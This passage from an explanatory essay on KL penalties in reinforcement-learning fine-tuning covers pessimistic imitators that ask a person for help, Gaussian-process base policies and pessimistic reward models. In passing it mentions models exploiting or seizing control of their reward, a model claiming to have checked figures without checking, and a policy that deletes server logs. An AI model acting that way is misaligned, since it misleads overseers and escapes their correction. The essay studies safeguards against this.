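This can greatly increase the penalty. If both policies have a standard deviation of 0.5 and their means differ by 1, the divergence is 2 nats. If the base policy's standard deviation shrinks to 0.05, the divergence rises to 247 nats. The gradient also grows in proportion to the inverse square of that standard deviation, and training becomes slow and unstable. Setting a minimum standard deviation limits this growth, but the penalty still pulls the agent towards movements for which the base policy had no evidence. Rudner and colleagues instead used a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty increases away from its data, and trained robots that significantly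 outperformed the best existing methods on walking and hand-manipulation tasks.

Rudner and colleagues' remedy weakens the penalty in unfamiliar situations, where Cohen and colleagues fear it is already too weak. Rudner's group wanted agents to learn quickly and had a reward they could rely on, so it made sense to weaken the penalty where the base policy offered no useful guidance. When the reward is doubtful, weakening the penalty is dangerous, but an overconfident base policy is hardly a safeguard either, because it holds the agent close to an arbitrary guess.

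Small errors on the demonstrations don't guarantee small errors in use. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that, for some well-behaved control problems, any simple policy learned from demonstrations can have errors in use exponentially larger than its errors in training.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the base model with a pessimistic imitator, which two of them developed earlier with another colleague. Like the Bayesian imitator, it considers many hypotheses about the trusted policy, but it keeps only the more plausible ones. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any remaining hypothesis gives it, instead of averaging them. These minimums usually add up to less than one, and with the leftover probability, a person chooses the action.

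Suppose that a server fails in a new way, and the imitator has two hypotheses about what its human operators would do.

| Action | Hypothesis with weight 0.9 | Hypothesis with weight 0.1 | Bayesian average | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 99% | 60% | 95.1% | 60% |
| Restart | 1% | 10% | 1.9% | 1% |
| Delete the logs | 0% | 30% | 3.0% | 0% |
| Ask for help | | | | 39% |

A policy that always deletes the logs has a KL divergence of only 3.5 nats from the Bayesian average but an infinite divergence from the pessimistic imitator, so any finite limit on divergence from the imitator rules it out.

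As long as the true hypothesis is among those that remain, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the trusted policy. The overestimate in the formula for KL(π‖τ) is then at most zero, so any policy within b nats of the imitator is also within b nats of the trusted policy. This fixes the direction mismatch and avoids the need for a triangle inequality.

The imitator keeps a hypothesis if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. For the imitator to keep the true hypothesis with probability 1 − δ, α must be less than δ times that hypothesis's starting weight. If the shortest program that describes the operators is a million bits long, that weight is 2^−1,000,000. With a threshold this low, the imitator keeps an enormous number of hypotheses, and at first they will disagree about almost everything.

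Requests for help become rarer over time. The earlier work proved that the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum over unlimited time. This permits, for instance, a probability of t^−0.4 at step t, or about 6,600 requests in the first million steps. Whether that is tolerable depends on the job and on how quickly someone can answer.

The larger obstacle is that nobody knows how to compute the pessimistic imitator, or a good approximation of it, for a system the size of a language model, so Cohen and colleagues have no experiments on it. They suggest that a set of separately trained models might stand in for the hypotheses. But networks trained on the same web pages could easily share a mistake, and Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this approach where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the set covers every relevant possibility.

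Readers on the forum LessWrong raised a different worry, that Cohen and colleagues' proposal works only until someone wants an AI system to do what people can't. One argued that if past rewards are a good guide to a new situation, past behaviour probably is too. Another replied that people can judge unfamiliar results better than unfamiliar methods. For example, they might reasonably reward a system for curing malaria even if it took steps no person would have thought of. Cohen and colleagues concede the main point. They expect their approach to rule out some of what a more capable system could achieve, though they still expect it to allow decently superhuman performance.

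Designers can also put the pessimism into the reward. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) compares fine-tuning on an ordinary learned reward with fine-tuning on one trained to be pessimistic. The KL penalty greatly improved results with the ordinary reward, but with the pessimistic reward the model did better without the penalty and produced good responses while far from the base model. So distance from the base model wasn't harmful in itself in these tests. But this approach relies on the reward being pessimistic on whatever responses the model produces, which is as hard to verify as the base model's probabilities.

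### Bad behaviour in the data

Even a perfect imitation of the training text would not be enough if that text isn't trustworthy. Language models learn from abuse, propaganda and bad advice as well as careful writing, and a faithful base model reproduces each in proportion to how often it appears. Korbak and colleagues note that fine-tuning is commonly used to penalise models for offensive or harmful text. Developers who do this want the policy to move away from the base model in those respects.

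Good demonstrators have faults too. *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (2026) gives the example of a human driver who sometimes speeds or strays from the lane. Researchers who train machines on such data therefore add explicit constraints to the learned policy. The paper also mentions that behavior that is safe for the demonstrator may be unsafe for a learner with a different body, such as a robot that learns to walk from recordings of people. Similarly, a careful writer who states "I checked this figure" has usually checked it, but a language model can learn to write the sentence without learning to check.

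Cohen and colleagues allow for imperfect demonstrators by trusting them only to avoid the particular outcomes designers worry about. This is reasonable for outcomes such as seizing control of a reward process, which hardly anyone attempts, but it doesn't help with lies or flattery, which are common. A commenter in another LessWrong discussion, *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, raises a similar concern about plans, suspecting that the penalty mostly keeps individual sentences natural, so a model could still argue its way to exploiting the reward in long, well-written paragraphs.

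The tilted target can preserve or amplify faults in the base model that the reward doesn't measure. Suppose that 2% of the base model's answers about some medicine give an outdated dose, and that these answers earn the same rewards as the others. The error rate then stays at 2% for every β, because the tilt changes the relative probability of two responses only when their rewards differ. If the outdated answers also sound slightly more confident and raters like confidence, the error rate rises. As with the insults, correcting the error would add little to the KL penalty, but somebody has to notice it and change the reward to account for it.
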